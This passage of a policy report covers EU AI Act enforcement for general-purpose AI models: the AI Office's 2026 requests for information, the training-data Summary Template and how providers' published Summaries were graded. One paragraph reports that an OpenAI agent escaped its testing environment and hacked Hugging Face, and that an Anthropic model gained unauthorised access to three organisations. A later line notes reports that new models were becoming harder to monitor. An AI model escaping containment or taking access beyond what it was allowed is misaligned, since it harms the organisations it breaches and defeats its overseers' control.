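Companies that signed the Code could expect the AI Office to focus on whether they followed it. Companies that did not sign could compare their own measures with the Code, and might receive more requests for information. Orrick noted that the Guidelines give no legal basis for expecting non-signatories to report before the AI Office asks.

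The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines since. In an update in late July 2026, Mayer Brown (2026) dated guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, as the Commission's download page gives 2025.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks. It sent the first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The date cannot be 29 August, as some accounts have it, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* was online by 26 August and quoted Virkkunen as confirming that the Commission had used the powers that week.

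Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, put the number at more than 30 and attributed it to the Commission's briefing that day.

The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. TIC's en la Web reported that the copyright and transparency requests went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published a Summary. Mätzler reported that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. He concluded that the AI Office expected companies to have already checked whether they met the GPAI and systemic-risk criteria. A company that had decided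 it was below a threshold would be wise to have kept its calculation.

The safety questions followed serious incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post.

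On 11 September, Regnier told journalists that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The two companies were probably among those that received requests in August, since those requests covered much the same subjects.

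Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents, and the Guidelines do not resolve the question. Under the Guidelines, providers of systemic-risk models must report serious security breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters. This wording fits an attack on an AI company better than an attack by the company's model on someone else, though an attack by the model could still count as a serious incident if it led to one of the harms listed in the Act. The Guidelines also barely address models still under development, which makes the Act's coverage even more open to dispute when an agent escapes from a test.

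Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed up its questions with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare, including how much compute they use, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Guidelines are open to this criticism because every threshold in them starts with the company's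 own estimate. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have fined no GPAI provider and ordered no model off the market.

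## The Template of 24 July 2025: what providers must disclose, and what they have published

A company that counts as a provider under the Guidelines fills in the Template, a six-page form of tick boxes, lists and short descriptions, to produce its Summary. The Summary must cover all data used at every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. It need not cover documents that a finished model retrieves to answer a question, unless the model learns from them.

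### What each part of the form requires

In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model and describes the training data as a whole. For each modality (text, images, audio, video), it ticks one of three size ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The provider also describes the languages and the kinds of content, such as fiction, press articles or source code, and gives the date of the most recent data.

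The second part is a list of sources, and the level of detail varies widely between them.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and its modality |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
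| Scraped data | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, collection period, types of website, and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it comes from conversations with the model or from the provider's other services, with a general description of those services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the GPAI models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any other models |
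| Anything else | A description, for example of digitised books or human feedback |

In the third part, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining. It also describes in general terms how it kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the data. It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable.

The provider must put the Summary in a visible place on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model, it must update the Summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. One Summary can cover several models if its content would be identical for each, but it must name them all.

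### Why some sources need less detail

In the Explanatory Notice that accompanies the form, the European Commission said these differences balance rightsholders' interests against trade secrets. It reasoned that licensed data needs little disclosure because the rightsholders, as parties to the contract, already know about it, and that public datasets need more because the information in them is public anyway. Providers can leave a private dataset unnamed if nobody outside knows about it, and they do not have to reveal the exact mix of their sources. The European AI Office had summed up this last principle in January as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

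The reasoning about licences works well for a publisher that signs its own contract, but is less convincing for an author whose collecting society licensed a whole catalogue, because the form names neither the society nor the catalogue.

### From the January draft to the final text

Providers, rightsholders, academics and public authorities commented on the draft before the Commission finished it. These are the main changes:

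| Item | January draft | Final Template |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | Number of tokens or bytes, images, or minutes | One of three ranges per modality |
| Size of each source | Required | Not required |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of all data in the category | Those above 3% of the public data in any one modality |
| Licensed data | Size per modality | Whether there is any, and its modality |
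| Other private datasets | Names, where available, of those above 5% | Names of the main ones, only if publicly known |
| Scraped domains | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10% overall, "in a representative manner" across modalities |
| Small companies | Top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, except for systemic-risk models | The same, without the exception |
| User data | Size, and a list of services | General description of the services |
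| Synthetic data | Size, and name of the model | Names of models on the market, information about others |
| Opt-outs | Measures during and after collection | Measures before and during collection |
| Content removed | Whatever the provider considers "unwanted" | Illegal content |

Providers gained most from the removal of exact sizes. The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its lower end, so a model trained on 2 trillion tokens falls into the same range as one trained on 9 trillion. An exact figure would also have let outsiders check a provider's compute estimate for any model whose parameter count is public. For licensed data, a company that bought a thousand books gives the same answer as one that bought ten million articles.

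By contrast, the change to public datasets lowered the threshold for naming them from 5% to 3% of their combined size. A provider whose public datasets total 10 trillion tokens of text after filtering must therefore name every dataset above 300 billion tokens, rather than 500 billion. The percentage also limits how many datasets a provider must name, to at most 33 at 3% and 19 at 5%. A provider that used 50 public datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them.

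The final rules on synthetic data are also stricter, except that they don't require providers to disclose its size. Without these rules, a provider could train a private model on scraped data, train a second model on the first one's outputs and report only synthetic data for the second. To prevent this, the Commission required a general description of the private model's training data, if the provider knows it and rightsholders need it.

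### Which websites a provider must list

Website owners are most likely to learn something specific from the form's domain list. A provider that scraped 200,000 domains must list the top 10% by amount of content taken, which is 20,000 domains. It lists only the domain names, such as example.com, not the pages or works it copied.

A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5% of the domains it scraped or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. If it scraped 200,000 domains, it lists 1,000, or 0.5% of the total. The 5% limit matters only for companies that scraped fewer than 20,000 domains, so one that scraped 12,000 would list 600. Since the Commission dropped the exception for systemic-risk models, a start-up with one of the most advanced models could also stop at 1,000.

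MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that companies were unsure about the scope of the 10% rule. Comparing modalities is one obvious difficulty. A newspaper's entire archive is far smaller than a modest collection of videos, so a single ranking by file size would push text sites down the list. The January draft avoided this with a separate list for each modality. The final text requires a representative list but gives no method for producing one.

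The rule also covers only data that a provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would name the archive and list no domains.

### The objections and the Commission's replies

In January 2025, the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation warned in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* that providers could evade the 5% threshold by splitting datasets. A company could divide Common Crawl by language or country domain until no piece was large enough to report. The two organisations also expected a single threshold to favour video and image datasets, which are bigger than text datasets. They wanted a full list of datasets instead.

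The Commission accepted much of this. In the final Template, providers must measure a dataset "without splitting" it, filtering does not create a new dataset, and each modality has its own threshold. But the form gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of public datasets, so a provider may still be able to argue that each periodic snapshot is a separate dataset and that none exceeds 3%. The Commission did not adopt the full list, so outsiders cannot check whether a provider applied the threshold correctly.

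Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says the final text matched Open Future's own proposal in its categories of sources and its coverage of all training stages. It considers the required detail watered down, particularly by the broad size ranges.

Forty organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers condemned the Code, the Guidelines and the Template on 30 July 2025 in *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, the recording industry's trade body. They said the Template would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training, and that the Commission had largely ignored the rightsholders the disclosure duty was meant to help. They asked the Commission to revisit the package, and the European Parliament and the member states to challenge it.

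The European Commission had already argued in the Notice that requiring a list of individual works would go beyond the Act, which requires only a summary that, under its recitals, should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". For domains that providers do not list, the Commission recommended that they tell rightsholders on request whether they had scraped protected content from a particular site. Rightsholders could also turn to mediation or the courts.

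The Act's wording supports the Commission on individual works. The Commission's position on private datasets is weaker, because the same recital gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a Summary might list. The Commission relied on the recital's other instruction, to take account of trade secrets, but exempting every private dataset that is not publicly known gives that instruction a lot of weight. The request mechanism is also a modest concession, because it is voluntary and a provider can refuse to answer. In the example above, the owners of 180,000 unlisted domains would depend on it.

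Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argued that laws requiring transparency about training datasets will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind their systems stay hidden. The Template is open to that criticism because it leaves out how providers choose their data.

### The first Summaries

For months after August 2025, the largest companies published no summaries using the Commission's template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the duty began, and described its training data in a single sentence. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models followed with descriptions of a few lines, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025). All three companies had signed the Code, which committed them to publishing the Summary.

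Open Future suggested that the companies were waiting for someone else to go first while the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules. It also suspected they did not want to admit that they all train on much the same public data. If so, their domain lists would be nearly identical and reveal no real trade secrets. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, which Tech Policy Press published in March 2026, likewise linked the missing Summaries of OpenAI, Google and xAI to the lack of enforcement.

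The first systematic study appeared the same month. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for Summaries in January with search engines and AI tools, and by hand in model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that followed a similar structure without calling itself a Summary.

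To grade the five, they broke the form into 242 checks. One evaluator scored each applicable check as 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance, and a second verified the scores. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produced a transparency score, and the checks for accessibility and comprehension produced a usefulness score.

| Model (developer) | Transparency | Usefulness |
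|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

The results show that a small organisation can complete the form well. They are weaker evidence of how hard the form is for a company with complicated data. Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little, so it could score highly with a few short answers. Microsoft's low score is not evidence of a breach, because the company released Phi-4 in December 2024 and had until August 2027 to publish a Summary.

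The scoring is stricter than the law because Blankvoort and colleagues treated optional fields as compulsory. They had not yet tested their method with providers, rightsholders or the AI Office. Mozilla funded the work, and Gahntz, who works there, had also contributed to Open Future's call for a more detailed form.

### After enforcement began

The large companies started to publish as the enforcement date approached. At some point before that date, Maynard, in *EU AI Act training transparency*, counted eleven models from seven providers, now including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Those three had also published by 7 August 2026. This timing fits the theory that companies had been waiting for enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the January study,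 gave the summaries a typical grade of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The most serious fault was that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Some of the fields that affect the grades are optional, but this list is compulsory for any provider that scrapes the web. Without these lists, nobody could test Open Future's prediction that they would be nearly identical. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they had used, so website owners could not check whether it contained their pages. Mistral did not name its crawler, and site owners need the name to block it. The AI Accountability Lab also criticised vague wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. The Lab had trouble finding many of the documents; OpenAI had put its Summary on a general help page about the AI Act.

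By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 Summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that apparently lacked one. The table gives its figures for some of the large providers.

| Provider | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
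| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

The best grades went mostly to small European developers, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The number of missing Summaries is less certain than the number found, because some of the 46 models may be versions of a model that already has one. The lab acknowledged this in August, when it could not tell whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Even if it was, the Notice requires the provider to name Sol in Luna's Summary or publish a separate Summary for the additional data.

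The AI Office has acted on missing Summaries. Some of its August requests for information went to companies that had not published one. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. The requests may have had some effect. In early August the lab had found a Summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and by December it had also found them from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The overall increase in Summaries is a poorer measure of that effect, because it includes Summaries for several of Microsoft's older Phi models, which were not due until 2027.

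The AI Office appears to have done less about published Summaries that omit required information. It can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly and demand corrections, but it does not appear to have publicly ordered any. It will not check whether a provider used a particular work, so a rightsholder who suspects that a Summary is incomplete has to pursue that question with the provider or in court. According to Mätzler, the Office has launched a complaint tool.
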